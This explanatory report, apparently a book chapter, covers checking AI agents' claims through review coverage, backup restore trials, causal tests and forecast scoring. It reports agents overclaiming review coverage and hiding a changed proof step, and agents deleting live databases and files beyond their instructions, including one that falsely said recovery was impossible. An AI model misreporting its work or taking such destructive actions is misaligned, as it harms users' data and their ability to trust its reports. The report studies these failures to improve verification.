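In separate tests, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof. In some of its reports, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also said in those reports that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model may have reproduced a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file, but the reports alone are not enough to establish that.

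Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs with explicit overclaims, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. The paper bases its finding that overclaiming agents miss defects at 1.8 times the rate on this comparison. The false claim itself is unlikely to have caused the difference, since the overclaiming agents had read less and the mix of scenarios also differed. In runs with admissions, agents missed even more defects (76.8%), but they at least warned the user that the review was incomplete.

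### Reviews with subagents

Smyth and colleagues also tested the effect of delegation in 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. The agent had to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs and do all the work itself in the other half.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
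| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The paper concludes that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. The last two rows imply, however, that the number of misleading runs fell from about 276 to 183 with subagents, because fewer runs were incomplete. But when a review with subagents left files out, the report was less likely to disclose it. This may partly reflect which runs remained incomplete, since delegation probably completed some kinds of review more easily than others.

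A parent agent usually sees only a subagent's report, so if the subagent wrongly reports that it read all its files, the parent can repeat the claim in good faith. The harness can still detect the error by combining all the agents' records, as the benchmark does.

These rates come from demanding reviews and should not be generalized to all work by agents. The test has only five scenarios. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler versions did not reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased comparisons between developers. They keep the files and defects private so that future models cannot train on them, and other researchers need approval to repeat the exact test.

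### Illusory completion in search agents

A universal claim can fail even when it covers only a short list that the user supplied. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested web-search agents on 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions. The paper uses the term "illusory completion" for cases in which an agent treats a question as resolved although some conditions are unverified or violated. It calls the resulting answer "underverified", even if the answer is correct.

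To detect this, a language model follows each run and keeps a ledger. For every possible answer and condition, it records whether the search results support the condition, refute it or leave it open, and whether the agent treats it as met. The ledger reveals four patterns, which can occur together:

- Bare assertion: the agent states that a condition is met, without evidence.
- Overlooked refutation: the search results contradict a condition, but the agent keeps its answer.
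- Stagnation: the agent repeats searches that add nothing, then answers anyway.
- Premature exit: the agent answers without ever addressing a condition.

Without help, the agents gave underverified answers to between 52.1% and 94.9% of the questions. The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7% correctly, but about a third of its correct answers were underverified, which a test of only the final answers would have missed.

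Ko and colleagues then showed agents an updated ledger after each step, a method called LiveLedger. For a search agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b, the share of underverified answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Telling the same agent to check all the conditions before answering reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy to only 41.3%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, LiveLedger made little difference to either measure.

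The ledger is itself a language model's judgement. Human annotators agreed with its verdict 93% of the time, but they reviewed only 30 questions, all from short runs. In one published example, the question asked which rabbi had worked for two particular congregations, one of them in Philadelphia. The agent chose a rabbi, but the search result linking him to the Philadelphia congregation said only that he had officiated at a wedding. The ledger wrongly accepted this as evidence that he had worked there. It still marked the answer as underverified, but only because of a different condition, about dates.

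## Restore trials and claims that a change can be undone

Claim 8 in the invoice report, "The backup taken beforehand can be restored", is about what would happen if someone tried to restore the backup. A file listing isn't enough to verify it, because the listing could be the same whether the file held a complete copy of the database or a damaged one.

A better check is to restore the backup to a separate place and examine the result. One success supports the claim that the backup can be restored, at least under the conditions of the trial. If the trial fails, another method might still work, so one failure doesn't support the claim that the backup can't be restored.

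### From a file name to a working copy

The checks range in thoroughness from a quick look at a folder to a full restore trial. Someone checking claim 8 could stop at any of them, but each can expose a problem that the less thorough ones miss.

| Check | How to do it for claim 8 | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The backup exists | List the backup folder | The backup command failed or never ran |
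| It is recent enough | Compare its time with the start of the migration | The copy is from last week |
| It lies outside the reach of the same deletion | Find out where the file is and which accounts can delete it | One command could remove both the database and the backup |
| It can be read | Read the whole file and compare its hash with one from the time of the backup | The file is damaged |
| It restores in a scratch environment | Load it into an empty database | The backup needs a different version of the database software |
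| The data pass integrity checks and run the application | Compare totals with the original and open the ledger | A table is missing, or the program can't use the data |

A backup that passes all six checks may still lose too much data or take too long to restore for the company's needs. Claim 8 doesn't give the recovery point, which is the moment to which a restore returns the data, so anything people entered later is lost. It also doesn't give the recovery time, which is how long they have to wait before they can work again.

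Suppose the invoice database runs on PostgreSQL, a common database system, and the agent saved it to `books.dump` at 14:02, three minutes before the migration. A checker could run these commands:

```
createdb books_trial
pg_restore --exit-on-error -d books_trial books.dump
psql -d books_trial -c "SELECT count(*), sum(amount) FROM invoices"
```

The first command creates an empty scratch database, and the second loads the backup into it, stopping at any error. The third counts the invoices and totals their amounts, which the checker can compare with a snapshot from before the run. Invoice 118 should be missing from the restored ledger because the backup predates the repair. If it is there, the backup was made at the wrong time.

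The checker then has to open the restored data in the bookkeeping program. The delivered version, commit `9e41c07`, may need the tables as migration 0042 left them, so the trial should use the earlier commit `4b7d2aa`. If a company restored only the data, its current program might not be able to read it.

If `books.dump` is on the same disk as the live database, it fails the third check. It could still reverse a bad migration but would be useless if the disk failed. After a successful trial, the agent could make a more informative claim, such as "I restored the backup to a scratch database in six minutes, and it contains the data as of 14:02."

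### GitLab's missing backups

In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, confused two servers and deleted about 300 GB of the main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what the staff found when they looked for a copy.

| Method | What the staff found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's storage service | An empty storage folder, because the export program was for PostgreSQL 9.2 and the database ran on 9.6 |
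| Disk snapshots by the hosting provider | Nothing, because nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Live replica on a second server | Nothing, because an engineer had wiped it that evening while trying to repair it |
| Snapshots for the test environment | One copy almost 24 hours old, and one about six hours old that an engineer had made by hand |

The export job sent an email whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication. So the absence of warnings was no evidence that the exports worked.

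GitLab restored the six-hour-old snapshot and lost everything users had entered in the database since it was taken, which GitLab estimates at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Recovery took about 18 hours, mostly because the copy was on slow disks. The copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other programs of events, because GitLab removed these from its test data, so staff had to recover them separately.

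The snapshot GitLab used to recover its data had in effect already been through a restore trial, since the engineer had loaded it into the test environment that evening. Nobody regularly tested the normal backups because, according to GitLab, nobody was responsible for doing so.

### An agent that wrongly ruled out recovery

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, which sells software development tools, when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. In posts that LatestLY quotes, Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

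Most details of this case come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit confirmed the recovery. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson credits the company's checkpoints for it and says the agent had "hallucinated" that restoring was impossible. Replit then made the agent search its documentation before answering such questions.

Documentation is better evidence than a guess, but it describes how the feature should work, and a particular database may be an exception. Replit's *Data recovery* also lists a time limit of seven days of history for production databases on the Core plan, so an agent's claim that a customer can restore today's data could be true now and false in eight days.

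### Backups that disappeared with the database

In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. The volume held the company's live database.

In a post that Readwise reproduces, the founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were lost too. The newest backup he could recover was three months old. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the database.

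Railway then recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, both cited in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, agree that this took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Railway's engineer Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware, slightly more cautiously, describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

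Accounts differ on what happened to the volume's own backups. Crane wrote that the deletion had removed them, but Abdelwahab writes that it made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. He also mentions separate disaster backups at another site, but doesn't say which copy Railway restored from. Either way, the customer needed Railway's help to restore the data.

Not every customer may be able to recover a deleted volume. On 13 April, antjanlaban reported deleting the wrong volume with the same kind of API request in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. A Railway employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Nobody in the thread mentions the disaster backups, so it is unclear whether the data could have been recovered. Railway has since changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours.

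Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on how the data were destroyed. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer, docrocket-mad, lost the tables through a command inside the database and asked for the same help as PocketOS. The accepted reply was that Railway's safeguards cover deleted volumes but can't reverse a database command. Both threads are users' own accounts. If they are accurate, "Railway keeps backups" would be a poor basis for an agent's claim that it can undo any deletion.

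### File names without contents

Git can also make files seem recoverable when they aren't. It keeps a project's history in a `.git` folder, usually inside the project, where a careless deletion can reach it. Within that folder, the index lists the tracked files and `objects` holds their contents.

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds after being asked to rebuild a test copy of a project. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the old test copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location. These pointed to the live files, and the agent's cleanup followed them. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the deletion extended to Git's `objects` folder. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their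 contents.

The agent promptly told the developer that it had broken something. But if it had checked only Git's file listing, it could have added in good faith that the files were still in Git. Cloning the repository into an empty folder would have been a better test. The only source for this case is the developer's post, which is no longer online.

### Restoring data and reversing effects

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants to undo the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS failed the second requirement because only Railway could restore the volume.

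Sent messages fail the third. In the invoice example, the repair added 33 rows to the `reminders` table. If the program has already emailed those reminders to customers, restoring the backup removes the rows but can't recall the emails. It also removes any record of the emails from the database, so a second repair could send them again.

The company can sometimes compensate for an effect like this by writing to the customers again or refunding someone who paid an invoice twice, but the customers have still read the first email and the refund may involve a fee. A report should therefore distinguish "I can restore the table" from "I can undo the repair".

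Restoring data can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit text files, sometimes followed by a second writer, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit:

- Restoring a saved copy of the whole file always brought back the original text, but erased the second writer's changes.
- Restoring the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the edit protected those changes, but left the first edit in place.
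- Merging the versions removed the first edit and kept the second writer's work if the two were in separate paragraphs. If they overlapped, the program left the conflict for someone to resolve.

A similar problem occurred in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added to it. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so an integrity check that only compares the restored state with the original would count this as a success. For claim 8, the checker also has to find out what the bookkeepers have entered since 14:02. These tests were small and used artificial data. Only one writer changed the data at a time, so the tests don't cover changes made during the restore itself.

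### Undo tools for agents

Undo features for agents are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse outside effects such as payments.

Some undo features cover only part of what an agent can change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that saves the earlier contents of files it edits with its own file tools. That log would not include a file deleted by a shell command, so the agent also takes Git snapshots of the whole workspace. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return both its prompt and its workspace to an earlier point. On 82 engineering tasks, agents that could rewind completed more than agents that had to continue or start again. The test measured whether rewinding helps an agent finish its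 work. It did not cover reversing network requests or calls to outside services, which AgentRewind cannot undo.

Restoring only the workspace can make a report false. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring only the local files then removes the report but leaves the corrections in the database.

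Planarian therefore takes snapshots of local files and processes, and records a compensating action for each remote change. For a database command, it saves the affected rows first so it can restore them. It rejects any request it can't compensate for. Administration tasks took 1% to 3% longer as a result. But the prototype supports only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, which would not be true of a busy ledger.

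*POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of steps for undoing an action, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. Such a plan is more informative than a promise that the action is reversible, but someone has to try the steps to find out whether they work.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that delays actions nobody can undo. The program makes a reversible change, such as a hotel reservation, immediately, but holds an email until the rest of the task is ready. If the task fails, it cancels the reservation and discards the email. While the email is held, the agent receives only a message that it is queued, so the agent has no basis for reporting it as sent.

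To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials per method in which the task failed or was abandoned, so the email should never have gone out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 500 |
| Compensating actions after a failure | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

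Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code specific to the email tool. In a matching set of valid cases, every method delivered all 500 emails. In a separate test, a customer-service agent worked on 30 tasks with faults in 30% of its tool calls. It finished 17 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 16 with checkpoints, so Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is mainly that it holds back actions that can't be undone.

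The last row of the table shows how much depends on classifying actions correctly, and people may disagree about how to classify them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings stayed the same and 67 moved towards "harder to undo". A tool's label is therefore weak evidence for an agent's claim that it can reverse an action.

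### Restore trials during training

A restore trial on a live system takes storage, staff time and care, but a training environment is disposable. After an agent claims that its backup can be restored, a grader can delete the database, follow the agent's instructions, compare the result with its own snapshot of the starting state, and reward the claim accordingly. The grader has to keep that snapshot out of the agent's reach, or the agent could pass the trial by copying it.

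If every backup in training worked, an agent could earn the reward by always claiming that recovery was possible. Some environments should therefore contain an empty backup file, or a backup on the same volume as the database. Others could imitate the Replit case, with a recovery feature that works even though the first error message suggests it doesn't. An agent would then have to investigate before claiming that recovery was possible or impossible.

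These trials leave out much of what went wrong in the real cases. A small training database restores in seconds, so the agent never faces an 18-hour wait. GitLab's export failed because it ran on a different server from the database, with different software. A sandbox with a single machine can't reproduce that fault. A typical sandbox also has no colleagues who add invoices after the backup, and no customers who have already read the reminders.

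Developers can simulate some of these conditions, for instance with a second program that keeps editing the data. An outside provider whose staff might find another copy is harder to simulate. Before a company relies on claim 8, it still needs a trial with its own backup, on servers like those it would use in an emergency.

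## Controlled comparisons and claims about causes

In claim 9 of the invoice report, "The `parse_date` change fixed the missing invoices", the agent attributes the result to one edit. Agents usually support such a claim with evidence that the failure occurred before the edit and not afterwards. But this agent also ran a migration, and it may have restarted the program or cleared a cache. Any of these could have brought the invoices back. If the failure is intermittent, it may also just not have occurred during the last check.

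In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) define a cause as a preceding event without which the effect would not have occurred. They conclude that only an experiment can establish that something is a cause. Someone has to remove the supposed cause and check whether the effect still occurs.

### Applying and reverting one change

For claim 9, a checker can run this experiment on a scratch copy built from the backup and the last commit before the agent began:

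1. Reproduce the failure by running the old program and confirming that the 33 invoices are missing from the ledger.
2. Apply only the `parse_date` change, run the program again and count the invoices.
3. Revert only that change, run the program again and count once more.

If the invoices appear at step 2 and disappear at step 3, the edit caused the difference under these conditions. The checker should restart the program and clear the cache at every step, so that neither the restart nor the cleared cache can explain a difference between the runs. The checker also has to reload the backup each time, because otherwise the ledger rows from step 2 would still be there at step 3 and the edit would seem irrelevant.

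Step 1 is easy to skip, but if the scratch copy never had the failure, the failure's absence at step 2 is not evidence that the edit fixed it.

Sometimes one rerun is enough to contradict a causal claim. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a setup routine and said this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every block of database commands began with a comment and the routine discarded such blocks.

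### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the invoices go missing only when two programs write to the ledger at the same moment, so only some imports fail. If a share *p* of imports fails and the edit does nothing, the probability of *n* clean imports in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for a clean random sample.

| Failure rate before the edit | Chance of 10 clean runs if the edit did nothing | Clean runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
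|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

Ten clean runs are overwhelming evidence that something changed if the bug used to appear in 80% of runs, but almost no evidence if it used to appear in 1%.

The failure rate is an estimate. If a checker saw one failure in ten runs of the old version, the true rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 44%, so the old version needs many runs too. Alternating between the two versions helps, because a quiet hour on the server would then affect both.

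### Two changes that work only together

Suppose the bookkeeping program tries to read each invoice once and marks it as rejected if it can't. Migration 0042 removes the mark from the 33 missing invoices, so that the program tries them again, and the new `parse_date` can read their dates. Testing all four combinations gives these numbers of restored invoices:

| | Old `parse_date` | New `parse_date` |
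|---|---|---|
| Without the migration | 0 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| With the migration | 0 of 33 | 33 of 33 |

In the three-step test above, all 33 invoices would still be missing at step 2, and the checker might conclude that the edit was useless. A checker who started from the finished repair and reverted only the edit would see the invoices disappear and conclude that the edit was the fix. Reverting only the migration would equally support the claim that the migration was the fix.

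The fix requires both changes, so if a colleague copies only the edit to another office's server, the invoices there will stay missing. A correct version of claim 9 would be that the two changes together fixed the problem and that neither works alone. Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of changes grows, since ten changes have 1,024 combinations.

### Delta debugging and bisection

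Delta debugging is a way to search a large set of changes without trying every combination. Andreas Zeller introduced it in a 1999 paper, *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, for finding which changes broke a program. To find which changes repaired one, the checker swaps the roles and looks for a small set that brings the invoices back. The version that Cleve and Zeller describe works as follows:

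1. Split the changes into two halves and test each half alone. If one half has the effect, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither does, split the changes into smaller groups. Test each group alone, then test everything except that group. Whenever a test shows the effect, continue with only the changes in that test.
3. Stop when the groups are single changes and removing any one of them makes the effect disappear.

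Suppose the agent made eight changes, including the migration (change 3) and the `parse_date` edit (change 6). Neither half of the changes restores the invoices on its own, and neither does any of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. But the invoices still return with 1 and 2 left out, then also 7 and 8, then also 4, and finally also 5. After 16 different tests, only changes 3 and 6 remain.

Removing eight changes one at a time would have been quicker. Delta debugging is more useful when there are thousands of changes and nearly all are irrelevant. In one of Zeller's cases, a 178,000-line update had broken something in GDB, a debugger. He divided the update into 8,721 changes, and delta debugging found the one responsible in 470 tests, which took about a day at an average of 190 seconds each. Most tests were inconclusive because an arbitrary subset of the changes rarely made a consistent program.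 Grouping the changes by function reduced the search to 97 tests, or about four hours.

The method assumes that a program can run the test, that the test gives the same answer each time, and that the effect is absent with none of the changes and present with all of them. The method only guarantees that no single change can be dropped from the result without losing the effect. Dropping two together might still preserve the effect, and a completely different set of changes might also produce it.

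Bisection is simpler and suits changes that form a sequence, such as a series of commits. To find where a failure began, the checker tests the middle commit, moves to the earlier half if the failure is present and to the later half if it isn't, and repeats. A thousand commits take about ten tests. This works if the failure, once introduced, is present in every later commit. If it disappeared and returned, bisection finds one of the commits where it began, not necessarily the first.

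Intermittent failures are a particular problem in bisection, because one wrong verdict sends the rest of the search into the wrong half of the commits. If a faulty commit fails the test in 10% of runs, it still has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 runs in a row and being wrongly cleared. If the search tests ten commits this way and all are faulty, the chance of clearing at least one is 38%. Even a correct search may end at a commit that only exposed an older fault.

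### Where the but-for test fails

The tests so far check whether the invoices would have returned without the edit. This but-for test gives odd results when more than one cause is sufficient. Suppose the migration instead rewrites the 33 dates with slashes, so that the old `parse_date` can read them, and the program retries rejected invoices by itself. Either the edit or the migration alone would then restore every invoice. Reverting just one of them would make no difference, so by the but-for test neither caused the recovery. But if both were reverted, the invoices would still be missing. Delta debugging would report whichever change it tested first.

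The but-for test can also give the wrong answer when something else would have produced the same result later. Suppose the edit restored the invoices at three in the afternoon, but a nightly job would have restored them anyway. The invoices would have been there the next morning even without the edit, so by the test the edit was not the cause, although it had restored them before the job ran.

In 2005, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causes, meaning the causes of a particular event in a particular history. They represent events as variables and use equations to describe how each depends on the others. An event is a cause if the effect depends on it while certain other facts are held fixed. In the example of the nightly job, if we hold fixed the fact that the job restored nothing that night, the invoices would have stayed missing without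 the edit, so the edit was a cause.

When the edit and the migration are each sufficient for the outcome, the 2005 definition allows the comparison to switch the migration off. The edit then makes a difference, so it counts as a cause, and so does the migration by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 revision holds other facts only at their actual values, so the cause is the pair of changes and the edit is only part of it. The company may not care which definition is better, since the four-way table shows what would happen under each combination. But a grader that must mark claim 9 as true or false has to choose a definition.

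### Removing a symptom without finding its mechanism

An agent often claims that its edit fixed a problem and explains why the edit worked. A revert test checks whether the edit made the difference, but it may not show whether the explanation is correct. In case r4210 from Yang and colleagues, a desktop application played no sound. Its audio passed through components that adjusted the volume, then through a "destination" component that turned it into a stream for the player. A delegated assessment suggested that the destination might not be receiving audio from the earlier components. The final report stated as fact that the destination produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data".

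The agent wrote a replacement that built without errors, but the successful build didn't show what had caused the silence. A later version successfully bypassed the whole processing chain, so the fault was likely in the chain, but the bypass removed other components along with the destination. Someone could have isolated the destination by replacing it alone, or by feeding it a known tone and measuring the output.

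Claim 9 also implies a mechanism, that the program could not read dates with hyphens. To test this, a checker could enter two invoices that differ only in date format into the old version. If only the one with the hyphenated date goes missing, the explanation is right for that invoice, but other invoices may be missing for other reasons.

### How well agents find causes

Most recent experiments on automated diagnosis try to identify the step responsible for a failed agent run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) gave language models failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, but these methods read the log without making the correction.

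The human labels used as the answer key are also uncertain. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and found the label doubtful in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in an average of 53% of the other 15 cases and in 7% of the doubtful ones. In one doubtful case, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made an error, so it is unclear which one should be labeled as at fault.

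Counting apparent causes over many runs does not solve the problem. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that agents read. Responses from online services carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the tasks studied, so the high count is not evidence that these responses are especially dangerous.

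DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, tests its diagnoses by editing the suspected plan or instruction, keeping everything before it and rerunning the agents from that point. On two sets of tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the diagnoses and left the rest undecided. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, in which case no single step is decisive.

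*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a rerun to improve the diagnosis. The method picks a suspect step, writes a correction specific to that diagnosis and replays the run with it. If the outcome changes from failure to success, the method compares the two runs and revises the diagnosis. The paper reports that it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same auditing model on all four benchmarks, with the largest gains on structured records of tool use.

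REFLECT also includes two controls, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe as a placebo and a correction at the wrong step. The controls matter because any extra message, or a second attempt alone, might make a failed run succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that the study does not measure whether its replays match the original runs.

An agent can succeed on a second attempt even if the repair did nothing, so Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, credit a repair only with its net gain, which is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate when the agent reruns from the same point with its original action. If the original action succeeds on 30% of reruns, a repair that has no effect will pass a single-rerun test 30% of the time, and a test that requires two successes out of three 22% of the time. In their experiments, simple acceptance rules like these chose repairs whose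 net gain was 0.23 to 0.58 lower than that of repairs chosen by comparing success rates over many reruns.

The best repair also depended on which model continued the run. In a simulated household, Liao and Liang used reruns of a larger model to choose repairs for a smaller one, which lowered the smaller model's probability of success by 0.25. In one failed run, for example, the smaller model's best repair was at the first step, where the larger model succeeded without help and so gained nothing from the repair. A finding that a step caused a failure may therefore hold for one agent but not for its replacement.

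### When nobody can run the comparison

All these tests need the original starting conditions, and a saved copy may lack some of them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random. Each restored snapshot had the same hash as the saved one, but the continuation still differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. The snapshots did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position as well eliminated the differences.

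Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because the copies all agreed. The final scores never differed either, because the test program retried failed calls until they worked. The language model also adds randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same random seed, none of four pairs of answers matched. So comparing agents usually requires success rates over many runs of each.

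Some production failures happen only once. If invoices vanished on a night when two imports overlapped and the network was slow, a backup can restore the data but not those conditions. An agent can destroy the evidence, for instance by restarting every service before anyone has reproduced the fault. Some systems cannot be reset because customers are using them or because the failure involved a payment through a bank.

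In such cases the records may still rule out some causes, but claim 9 is undecidable if they leave more than one. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents that, where it can, replays a failure while varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If that does not isolate the cause, the system keeps the label "multi-cause" or "unknown", so that training does not teach the model to work around a broken tool. The invoice agent could likewise leave the cause open by writing, "The invoices came back after the migration, the `parse_date` change and a restart. I did not test these changes separately."

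## Later outcomes and claims about the future

Claim 10 in the invoice report, "The nightly job will not run slower", is undecidable when the agent makes it, because no records of those nights exist yet. It can be decided later if someone sets an end date and defines "slower".

### Resolution criteria

Forecasters write resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding later whether a forecast came true. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated practice questions from news articles and gave each one a source of truth, a resolution date and an answer format. One question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and parliament's official announcement settles it. A running time varies from night to night, so claim 10 needs more detail:

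| Element | Choice for claim 10 |
|---|---|
| Measure | Median running time of the nightly job |
| Threshold | 42 minutes, which is 5% above the median for the thirty nights before the repair |
| Period | The first thirty nights after the company installs commit `9e41c07` |
| Conditions | The same server and at most 10,000 new invoices a night |
| Data source | The scheduler's log, which the agent cannot edit |
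| Unfinished or unrecorded runs | Count as longer than 42 minutes |

The claim then becomes "The median running time over those thirty nights will be at most 42 minutes." The median can stay within that limit even if a few nights are very slow, so a company that needs the job to finish by six every morning should set a limit for the longest running time instead.

The last row matters because a job that hangs may never log a finishing time. If the checker discarded nights without one, the result would leave out the worst nights. Zhao requires an organization to fix all such choices before any verdict. Otherwise the agent could see a 9% slowdown and then set the threshold at 10%.

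Even with these criteria, the outcome shows only whether the job became slower. Determining whether the repair caused the slowdown requires a controlled comparison.

### False forecasts and unreasonable ones

Suppose the agent times the job on a copy of the database, finds no difference and makes its prediction. A week later, another team installs a backup program that competes for the disk, and the median rises to 55 minutes. The prediction was false but reasonable. An agent that never looked at the job might make the same prediction and be right.

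To judge the forecast itself, a reviewer has to know what evidence was available at the time. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a forecaster's avoidable error into two parts. The information gap is the error from not finding available evidence, and the reporting gap is the error from stating a probability that doesn't fit the evidence found. An agent that never timed the job has an information gap. If it timed the job, saw the running time double and still predicted no slowdown, it has a reporting gap. The tool-call log can help distinguish the two.

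### The Brier score

An agent can also state a probability, such as "I am 90% sure that the median will be at most 42 minutes." The Brier score measures the error of such a forecast as (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong.

If the actual chance of the event is 70%, stating 70% gives the lowest average cost:

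| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

This works for any actual chance *q*, because the average cost is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* = *q*. An agent that doesn't know *q* therefore minimizes its expected score by stating the probability it believes. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. The absolute difference between *p* and *y* is not strictly proper. If the chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.42, while stating 100% gives a lower one of 0.30, so the agent would do better by exaggerating.

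A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. One outcome is little evidence of calibration, because even a calibrated forecaster is wrong on about one in ten such forecasts. Out of 100 independent forecasts at 90%, it would usually get between 84 and 96 right, so a result of 75 would be good evidence of overconfidence. Forecasts for thirty nightly runs of the same job are not independent, since one slow query could affect every run.

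Expected calibration error groups forecasts by stated probability, compares the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened, and averages the differences. Forecasts can have a low error without being useful. If 5% of all repairs slow something down, an agent that says "5%" every time is almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish risky repairs from safe ones.

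### Training on questions with known outcomes

Most experiments with forecasting rewards use public events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the betting market Polymarket and on similar generated questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five strictly proper scores as rewards, using news events 7 to 90 days ahead. Ye and colleagues trained an agent that searches dated news articles before each forecast.

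| Study | Test set | Brier score before training | After training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 1,265 questions | 0.215 | 0.190, combining seven forecasts | 0.151 for Polymarket's prices |
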